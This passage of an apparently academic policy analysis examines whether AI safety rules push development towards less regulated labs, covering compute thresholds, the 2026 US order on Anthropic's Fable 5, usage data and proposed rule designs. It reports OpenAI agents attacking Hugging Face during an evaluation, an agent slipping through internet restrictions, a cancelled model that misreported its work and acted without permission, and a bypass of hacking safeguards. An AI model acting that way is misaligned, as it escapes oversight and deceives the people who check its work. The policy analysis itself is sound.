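A compute threshold works best when ability comes mainly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators liked such thresholds because more computing reliably produced better models, so they could roughly predict what a training run would yield. The chips and electricity were also scarce enough to track, and only a few rich companies could afford them.

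Caputo argues that this arrangement was already breaking down in early 2025. Developers had started to improve their models by giving them more computing time to reason about each answer. That computing happens when someone uses the model, so it does not obviously count towards a training total. The EU can designate a model below its compute threshold, but Caputo expects officials with limited staff to rely on the threshold and a short list of known companies. If many companies found other ways to make highly capable models, the list would soon be out of date.

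Caputo argued partly that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which he acknowledged was disputed. But the criticism requires only that other methods also add ability. So far, the criticism has mattered little in practice for the large developers, because their reasoning models start from large pretrained ones and often pass the thresholds anyway. California's law, which came after Caputo's article, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

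The problem is greater for the neolabs. A model that keeps learning after release has no final total for training compute, so it could start below a threshold and pass it months later on a customer's computers. Its safety case would have a similar problem, because the model in use a year later would differ from the one an assessor examined. For an agent that learns in a simulated world, it is unclear whether the compute spent on the simulation counts as training. It is also unclear whether AMI's models fall under the EU's duties, which cover models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A world model for factory machines might not qualify at any size.

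A little evidence suggests that unfamiliar designs can need less computation. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI published a model for interpreting images with 1.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It reportedly matched the best models with 2 billion parameters and needed about a third as many decoding operations. Decoding happens when the model is used, so this is not evidence that training needs less computation.

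*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It recommends that lawmakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. Anthropic has proposed a threshold based on spending, which could cover a company with plenty of money but no sales.

Measuring ability directly can also favour familiar designs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay from around November 2026, proposes shared thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A world model that learns from video or an agent that learns in a simulator need not have a meaningful perplexity score. OpenAI wants standards to suit different technical approaches and would use other evaluations as well. Assessing the systems discussed here would depend mostly on those other evaluations,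 many of which don't exist yet.

### Why a new laboratory is not evidence of displacement

Senior researchers with unfamiliar ideas have left large, regulated companies and set up laboratories that are not subject to the most extensive duties. The timing can also look suspicious, since LeCun left Meta two months after California passed SB 53 and three months after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began.

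But those laws gave Meta almost no reason to abandon world models. Neither law required a safety case for that research. Meta has to publish a framework in California whether or not it works on world models, and most of that framework covers the whole company, so dropping the research would save it very little. Meta also continued the research, so there is no sign that the rules deterred any project, and therefore no data from which to calculate a displacement rate.

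The other dates fit displacement even less well. Safe Superintelligence opened in Palo Alto in June 2024, 15 months before SB 53 became law. California was then considering a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that September, so a founder trying to escape safety rules would be unlikely to have chosen the state. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines appeared in September 2026, after all the laboratories in the tables had opened.

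The founders give scientific reasons for leaving. LeCun explains in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) that he thinks language models are a dead end. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that another founder, Louis Castricato, began to feel the same in his eighth year of studying them. These explanations deserve some caution, since a founder raising a billion dollars would be unlikely to admit that he had left to avoid safety tests. But LeCun had been arguing for world models since at least 2022, well before the laws, which makes the explanations more convincing.

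Founders' previous employers offer another weak clue about whether safety work is driving people out of the frontier laboratories. Radical Ventures found that more than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier laboratories combined. If safety work were the cause, one might expect OpenAI to have lost the most, because it has publicly gone furthest towards safety cases. However, OpenAI's procedure is very new, and DeepMind has spent many years hiring the kind of researcher who starts a laboratory.

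A convincing study would examine a rule that actually makes new types of system more expensive to develop. It would compare teams that left large companies to build unfamiliar systems with teams that left to build familiar ones, which the rule would affect less. Counting new laboratories before and after the rule would not separate its effect from that of funding for AI companies outside the largest laboratories, which was already growing fast. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten teams with unfamiliar designs left large companies in the two years before the rule and 25 in the two years after. If departures by teams with familiar designs doubled from 20 to 40 over the same period, general growth would explain 20 of the 25, and only the other five would suggest an effect of the rule.

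Following individual teams would provide stronger evidence. Ineffable's AlphaStar veterans and AMI's former Meta researchers show that groups do move together and continue related work. A researcher would also need to find that the old employer stopped a particular project because of the assessment, and that the same people then restarted it at a developer the rules don't cover. Internal emails or interviews could show this, as they showed why Boeing described its new software as part of an old system, but press releases about new funding cannot.

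Another sign would be growth that stops just below a threshold, as it does among French firms with almost 50 employees. One training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could be a coincidence, but a cluster of runs just below 10^26 FLOP, with hardly any just above it, would be difficult to explain without the law. Such a pattern would be harder to detect among neolabs than among French firms because there are only a few dozen neolabs. Bommasani and colleagues also found that AI developers are opaque about many important matters, so several neolabs could be keeping their training runs below the threshold without outsiders noticing.

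## How AI developers and users have responded to safety burdens so far

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers worldwide and restored Fable 5 on July 1. Rivals could keep selling their models in the meantime, so this is probably the closest AI has come to the natural experiments in banking.

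The comparison is still loose, because the order did not require a safety case and, as far as outsiders know, Fable 5 was a more powerful model of a familiar type. The episode doesn't show how large the novelty premium is, but it gives some idea of how users and rivals respond when a safety measure takes a leading model off the market.

### An order for one company

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos, with extra safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its older models stayed available.

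The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around the safeguards that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, which exposed minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. It also said that no developer can yet prevent every such bypass. If that is right, no safety case could have established what the government was asking for.

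Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought that applying the same rule to every laboratory would make frontier development unprofitable, and might even make it illegal because so many researchers are foreign. That would have given laboratories a strong reason to move research abroad, but the order ended too soon to show whether they would. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The department lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

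### Where the traffic went

The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. An unsigned blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), used the data to work out each company's share of traffic in June.

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
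| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Fable 5 was available for the first few days of the second week. A few days after it became unavailable, Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. According to the blog post, GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

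These numbers are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. MiniMax, a Chinese company that the order did not affect, lost 4.3 percentage points over the same two weeks, compared with Anthropic's 3.1. Total traffic was also growing, from about 24 trillion tokens a week (a token is a piece of a word) to 32 trillion. Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before it released Fable 5, its best model, to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, when that model was unavailable.

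If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share, it would have handled about 1 trillion more tokens in the last week of June than it did. With its share from the first week as the baseline, the shortfall is only about half a trillion. GLM models gained about 1.9 trillion tokens a week over the same month, so even if the full 1 trillion went to GLM, nearly half of GLM's gain came from somewhere else. The zeros in the table are misleading because an older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day.

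The daily figures suggest that users responded much more to the release of GLM-5.2 than to the loss of Fable 5. On the three days after Anthropic shut off Fable 5, GLM traffic was between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual level. Two of those days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on June 16, the day the blog post gives for the announcement of GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, puts the launch three days earlier, but the traffic fits the later date better.

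A good, cheap Chinese model can gain users quickly even when nobody has withdrawn an American one. The blog post cites a RAND estimate that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

### A trend that began earlier

Chinese models had been gaining on OpenRouter for months before the order. Their share averaged 11 percent in 2025 and had been above 30 percent every week since February 8, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending November 22 they led American models for the 30th week in a row, so the lead began around the start of May, about six weeks before the order.

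Price explains much of this. A million tokens of input plus a million of output cost developers $60 with Fable 5, $30 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.80 with GLM-5.2, according to *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも* (一色, 2026), a Japanese review of the data. The Decoder reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions of dollars.

The order may still have had a slower effect. Shen reports that it led developers and businesses to reconsider how much they depend on American technology. A company that now keeps a Chinese model ready in case of another cut-off might use it more later. That increase would be hard to separate from the effect of price. In Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), a UBS analyst says that large technology firms' interest in Chinese open models accelerated from May to June,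 so at least some of the acceleration came before the order.

OpenRouter's figures also cover only part of the market, because they leave out requests sent directly to developers and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. Token counts understate expensive work too. OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026), a Korean commentary, estimates that Anthropic handled 12 to 13 percent of the platform's tokens in the summer but received more than half the money.

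A better test would compare customers who lost Fable 5 with similar customers who kept it. American customers could have been the comparison group if Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, but it cut off everybody. Researchers can only compare customers before and after the cutoff, when several other things were also changing. For example, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Users who wanted a top American model therefore had fewer alternatives than usual, which should have made them more likely to move to Chinese models.

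### Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and released its weights on July 27. Some press reports connected the two events, including Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, which mentioned the American withdrawal when explaining how quickly Chinese developers were catching up.

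The order can hardly have caused Moonshot to build K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and a company doesn't design and train something of that size in five weeks. Moonshot had also already published the weights of a trillion-parameter model in July 2025, as The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reported. The commentator thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on a general index of capability was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If the order had pushed a lot of talent or money towards Moonshot, its models would probably score above that line eventually, but five weeks is too soon to see the effect.

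Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the download page for Moonshot's K3 model, announced a "new architecture" that changes how the model relates different parts of a text. SemiAnalysis relays Moonshot's claim that K3 makes about 2.5 times better use of added scale than its predecessor. So a developer outside the American order was trying a somewhat unfamiliar design. But K3 is still a large language model, and nobody has shown that an American company gave up the same design because of safety rules.

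Moonshot may have depended on Fable 5, the model that the government restricted. Anthropic and American officials accuse it of training K3 partly on Fable 5's answers, a technique known as distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but was nowhere near the whole explanation. If the accusation is true, taking Fable 5 offline would have slowed Moonshot slightly. The theoretical models in the earlier section leave this possibility out, since in them uncovered developers compete with covered ones but don't copy them.

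*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for K3 exhausted Moonshot's computing capacity, so the company stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days. Nonbank lenders had a similar problem when they could not sell their loans. Open weights partly solve Moonshot's shortage because other companies can run the model on their own machines, although the licence requires larger hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot first.

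Competition from K3 may have helped persuade Anthropic to make Fable 5 easier to get. After the order ended, Anthropic had planned to charge separately for the model, but from July 20 it included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change mainly to GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, another large American developer, and perhaps, to a lesser extent, to K3.

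### What a move to Kimi K3 does to risk

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking abilities in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, which measures how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

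| Test | Leading US models, safeguards off | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for developing attacks on a browser | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 was therefore much weaker, but its safeguards did not block any of this work. The testers had switched off the safeguards that come with the public versions of the American models. A criminal who switched from Fable 5 to K3 would get a less capable model, but one that would help with the crime. An ordinary programmer's switch would make little difference to anybody's safety. The risk from each unit of displaced use therefore depends heavily on who is switching, and the OpenRouter data don't include that information.

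The government could take Fable 5 away from every user in an evening, but nobody could do this with K3 after July 27, because people had their own copies. If an order moves even a small amount of use to open-weight models, the government cannot cut off that use with a later order.

### Pausing when rivals may not

Developers have also voluntarily slowed down, or refused to. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was essentially predicting displacement, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. But any company in a close race can say this about the others, so the argument permits a pause only when competition is weakest.

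OpenAI's response to an incident that summer was a small test of the prediction. During an evaluation in July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and stopped running its frontier models on research computers for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to do this work, checking each kind before allowing it to resume.

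In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. The company again paused training of its most capable models and reportedly resumed on October 1. During the pause, it also cancelled the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further.

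It is hard to say how much of this was a safety burden. Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is both more dangerous and a worse product, so OpenAI might have held it back for purely commercial reasons.

OpenRouter's figures do not suggest that the September pause sent customers elsewhere. The leading American models handled 21.8 trillion tokens in the week of September 7 and 19 trillion in the week of October 5, according to Yicai Global and *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper. Chinese models rose from 61 trillion to 87 trillion over the same period. But OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale throughout, so the pause gave customers no obvious reason to leave. DeepSeek also released a very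 cheap model, V4.1 Flash, on September 10, and by October it was handling 41 trillion tokens a week.

These national totals also seem to cover only the most popular models. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, led the September ranking with 18.2 trillion tokens but had dropped out of the top five a month later. A pause in training other models is unlikely to have caused that drop.

Anthropic may have gained a lead. thezvi thought it had a clear edge at the top of the market with Claude Opus 5.5 and suggested that it reciprocate by holding back new models of that class or above until around the end of the year, unless OpenAI or someone else caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to MacRumors. In August, it had itself paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meta said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

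OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it, but they did not simply speed up either. Even if Anthropic took the lead, development would not have shifted to a less regulated developer, because Anthropic is subject to the same Californian and European rules as OpenAI.

### Products that reached Europe late

Several companies have launched AI products in the EU months after launching them elsewhere. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch. Meta postponed its AI assistant in June 2024 and introduced it the following March. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones in spring 2025, around five months after it reached American ones.

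The disputes behind these delays were mainly about privacy and competition law, so the delays are weak evidence about safety rules. They do show that companies can respond to a regional burden by launching later in that region, as drug companies did when they launched in Britain before the United States.

A company can finish a product in California or Zurich and not offer it in Germany, without moving any researchers. Moving the research out of the EU would not help much either, because most of the EU's duties apply to any company that sells there. AMI Labs chose Paris for its headquarters after the EU's duties on general-purpose models had begun.

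European users waiting for a delayed product may have used another one, perhaps from a less careful company. But the main alternatives to Bard in 2023 were products such as ChatGPT, whose developer faced the same European privacy rules.

### Restrictions on chips and models

Gomes (2026) argues more broadly in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI moves demand towards less supervised providers. Gomes is particularly concerned about countries that cannot train large models themselves. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. If rich countries restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people elsewhere to use models informally, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western rules.

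He cites American export controls on chips since 2022 as evidence of this pattern. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free software lets people run the smaller ones at home, where no cloud company can monitor their use. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

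All of this is probably true, but little of it measures displacement. The smuggling case shows that some buyers evade the controls. If chips cost $30,000 each, the network moved roughly 5,300, about a quarter of the 20,000 in the earlier example of a training site. The growth of open models has many causes and might have been just as fast without export controls. The survey covers bans by employers rather than governments, and it recorded suspicions that staff use banned tools without counting how many switched to less safe ones.

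Chip controls also differ from a safety-case requirement because they burden foreign developers who may not be subject to any American safety rule. DeepSeek built R1 despite the controls, and Gomes reasonably takes this as evidence that they are not enough to stop capable models from appearing, but it doesn't show that any work moved away from a more supervised developer.

Gomes makes a stronger point about what happens after someone has a model. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for under 20 cents. This worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could retrain, so keeping the weights secret does not remove the problem. Such a small change would also take far less computing than the amount at which European duties apply to the person making it. Use can therefore become less supervised without anyone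 switching to a different model.

To test his claim about demand, a researcher would need usage figures from before and after the restriction, for countries that lost access to a product and similar countries that kept it. The June order looked like a chance to collect these figures until Anthropic switched the models off everywhere.

### How far open models trail

Users can replace a restricted model with an unrestricted one only if the second is good enough. Estimates of the capability gap in 2026 vary with the test. CAISI found in May that Chinese models were about eight months behind leading American ones across hacking, programming, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK institute estimated that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six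 to ten months for most of 2025. thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and most likely six, and thought it did better on tests than it would in practice.

The latest figure is lower. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (December 4, 2026) says that a newer Moonshot model took 93 days to match an American one on one index. On another index, it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. One model's result on a little-known index should not count for much against the government estimates.

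The gap roughly indicates how long a covered developer can be delayed before it loses its lead. Anthropic lost less than three weeks, so Fable 5 was still ahead when it came back. Stern found that a new type of medical device waits about seven months longer for approval than the next device of its type. If a safety case for a new type of AI system took that much longer, open-weight developers could match today's leading models before the review ended.

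That calculation is probably too pessimistic for the covered developer. Followers learn from the leader's published work and, if the accusations against Moonshot are right, from its models' answers, so they have less to copy when the leader waits. The months rivals take to catch up on familiar language models are also weak evidence of how fast they could reproduce an unfamiliar architecture that the leader had kept secret. The calculation may fit users better, since many will take a model that is six months behind if it costs a tenth as much.

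### Which work moved

| Episode | Use moved to less regulated developers | Development moved to them |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably a little | No sign; Moonshot must have begun K3 before the order |
| OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | No sign, since existing products stayed on sale | No sign; any lead probably went to Anthropic |
| AI products delayed in the EU | Possible, but unmeasured | No sign; companies delayed sales |
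| Chip export controls | Plausible, but unmeasured | No sign; the controls burden foreign developers directly |

The lack of any recorded shift in development offers limited reassurance, because the order and OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks, while a research group might take a year or more to leave a company, raise money and start again. Users should react sooner, since they can change models by editing a line of code, but even their reaction is hard to distinguish from the effect of a cheap new competitor. The burdens also weren't specific to new types of system. A company that expected every unfamiliar design to face months of extra assessment would have a much stronger reason to change its research plans than OpenAI or Anthropic had in 2026.

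## Rule designs meant to keep development inside the rules

A developer can fall outside a safety-case rule by staying small, working abroad or describing a new design as a version of an old one. It can also give its model away, which leaves no sales for a government to stop. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to close these routes, but each proposal leaves at least one route open.

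### Covering the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law should decide whom to regulate by looking at the company rather than the computing power used for a particular model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The law could then address all the risks created by the company's activities, including those not tied to a particular model, such as the leak of a powerful secret algorithm.

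Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against compute thresholds with OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet its training almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Caputo made a similar point about reasoning models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that lawyers would struggle to count the computing at all, and ask whether the total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart.

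They also ask what would happen if a developer's largest model discovered a more efficient architecture, and the developer used it to train a system that stays below the compute threshold. A compute-based law would need a special provision to cover that system, but a firm-based law would cover it anyway because the developer still spends more than $1 billion a year.

A firm-based law could also make Boeing's response less attractive. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer should disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk. This requirement would apply whether the company called the result a new model, a change to an old one or a new form of training. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as substantial, but the developer would gain less from describing a change as minor.

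A developer could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and so few firms build frontier AI that an attempt would be easy to notice. Their argument is weaker for minority stakes, because a large developer could still put $400 million into an independent laboratory it does not control, and the laboratory's spending would count separately.

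Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition might also miss some unfamiliar methods. It refers to training on "extensive, diverse datasets" with the aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ineffable Intelligence has that aim, but it wants its systems to learn from their own experience. Its lawyers could argue that a simulated world is not a dataset. The wording is meant only as an illustration, and a legislature could fix this easily.

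They concede a more serious weakness. If dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a law covering only the biggest spenders will not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules. The weakness matters a great deal for displacement because a small laboratory that takes up an abandoned design stays outside the law until its spending passes the threshold.

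### Counting spending as well as revenue

In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed applying the rules to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The spending test could cover a laboratory that sells nothing, unlike the revenue thresholds in California and New York.

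The hypothetical training site described earlier, with 20,000 chips and 28 megawatts of power, gives a rough idea of which laboratories the test would cover. Renting the chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million, or $12.5 million per megawatt. The table applies that price to FutureSearch's median forecasts of how much power each laboratory will have at the end of 2028.

| Laboratory | Money raised so far | Forecast power, in megawatts | Chip rental for a year |
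|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 28 | $0.35 billion |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion, less than half of it firmly confirmed | 120 | $1.5 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 160 | $2.0 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | 290 | $3.6 billion |
| Thinking Machines | At least $2 billion | 900 | $11.3 billion |

On these figures, four of the five would pass $1 billion a year in 2029 if they used most of their computing for research. But Thinking Machines and Reflection might use a lot of theirs to serve customers, and that spending may not count. AMI would fall short unless it also spent about $650 million on staff and other costs.

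The test would cover fewer of them today. AMI or Ineffable would have to spend nearly all its funding within one year to qualify. Safe Superintelligence is the most likely to qualify, since it would spend more than $1 billion a year if it spread its $8 billion evenly over less than eight years.

The spending test therefore works well for a laboratory that spends heavily and has no revenue, but it does little about cheap methods. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $140 million, so a laboratory could pay for seven in a year and stay under the limit. A laboratory must also meet the computing test to be covered, so one that spent $3 billion on a design needing only 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be exempt.

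Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less computing power over time and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of rules that apply only to developers whose models have dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A government could avoid this by running the tests itself, but it would first have to know which small laboratories to test.

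Under the framework, covered developers would publish a risk report every six months on the models they sell and any much riskier ones they use only internally. A company such as Safe Superintelligence therefore could not avoid reporting by releasing nothing. Each report would have to give enough reasoning for an outsider to reach a similar conclusion about the remaining risk, which makes it something like a safety case for the whole company. An independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

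Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

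This puts the burden of proof on the government. In Huber's terms, it is standard setting rather than screening. A developer with a harmless system could go ahead even if it had no way to prove the system harmless, so the bill would add little to the novelty premium and give few companies a reason to leave. It would also offer less protection against an unfamiliar system whose dangers nobody can yet demonstrate.

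The bill is an early private draft and one of several in circulation. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the company would not say how lawmakers had received it, and that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight.

### Smaller cases for smaller experiments

A rule can also keep development with the developers it covers by requiring less of them at the start. A developer running a small experiment on isolated computers would need only a short argument, mostly about why the system could not get out and who could use it. The developer would have to expand the safety case as the system became more capable or as more people gained access.

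Suppose a company wants to try ten unfamiliar designs, two of which will turn out to be worth building. If each design needs a $30 million safety case before any work begins, the cases cost $300 million in total, and the company may well try none of them. If a contained experiment needs only a $1 million case, the company spends $10 million on cases for the ten experiments and $60 million on full cases for the two good designs. The experiments also produce some of the evidence for the full cases, which matters when nobody has tested such a design before.

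Many developers already have policies broadly like this. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied twelve of these policies for common elements, including capability levels that would pose severe risks and require new precautions. In the 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI required safeguards before deployment for a system with "High" capability. For a system with "Critical" capability, it also required safeguards during development.

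Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to do something similar. His November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Authorities could stop any of these stages. This proposal is much closer to a mandatory safety case than the draft bill is.

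Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January 2027 while continuing small research projects. A graduated rule would work in roughly the same way, delaying the expensive training run until precautions improve but allowing small experiments to continue.

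The longer wait could reduce the leaders' advantage. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so a three-month delay could in the worst case use up between two fifths and three quarters of that lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because the company could sell the model in the meantime and its researchers could keep working. But the delays would recur with each big advance, and developers outside the rule would not face them.

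Supervised trials are another way to make initial compliance easier. The EU's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company agrees a plan with a national authority and tests its system for a limited time before selling it. At the end, the company gets a report it can use as evidence of compliance. If the company follows the plan in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act, though the company must still pay for any damage it causes.

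A sandbox could reduce the novelty premium in much the same way as the FDA's guidance on new devices, because the authority learns about the design early and can tell the next applicant what to provide. This depends on the authority having staff who understand the design. A national office that mostly reviews hiring software may be little help to a laboratory whose architecture only a few dozen people have worked on.

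Graduated rules have a more basic problem if a new method needs little computing. For example, if a rule counts experiments below 10^25 FLOP as small, a new design that needs a hundredth of the computing for the same ability could match today's 10^25-FLOP models at 10^23 FLOP. That would take the 20,000-chip site about three and a half hours. The developer could have a dangerous system before the rule required anything beyond the short case.

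A better rule would define a small experiment by its containment and its results as well as its size. The developer could run a few quick tests of the system's abilities at set points in training and stop if the scores were far above what it expected. This only works if suitable tests exist, and containment can fail, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model. Rogers's results for young types of medical device are another reason to be cautious about easing rules early. The lightest safety case should therefore require less paperwork and evaluation, but still require strict isolation.

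### Conditions on sales and on computing power

A country with a large market can require a safety case from everyone who sells there, much as the FDA and the EU already apply their rules to foreign companies. A developer then cannot avoid the assessment by moving its research abroad if it still sells there. Foreign competitors must also provide a safety case, so domestic developers do not lose customers in that market to rivals that skipped it.

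The strength of a market-access condition depends on how much a developer wants to sell in that market. A company that sells chatbots to consumers would find it hard to give up Europe. A laboratory that has no product, or that uses its system only to automate its own research, has no sales to give up.

Those laboratories still need chips, so a government could put the condition on the supply of computing power instead. Cloud companies would have to identify their large customers and refuse to supply enough computing for, say, 10^26 FLOP until the customer showed that a regulator had accepted its safety case. The rule would cover small and foreign laboratories as long as their suppliers obeyed the law.

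A customer could try to avoid notice by renting 5,000 chips from each of four cloud companies instead of 20,000 from one. Catching this would require suppliers to report to a common authority. If a laboratory bought its own chips, the check would have to happen at the time of purchase, possibly years before anyone knew what it would train on them.

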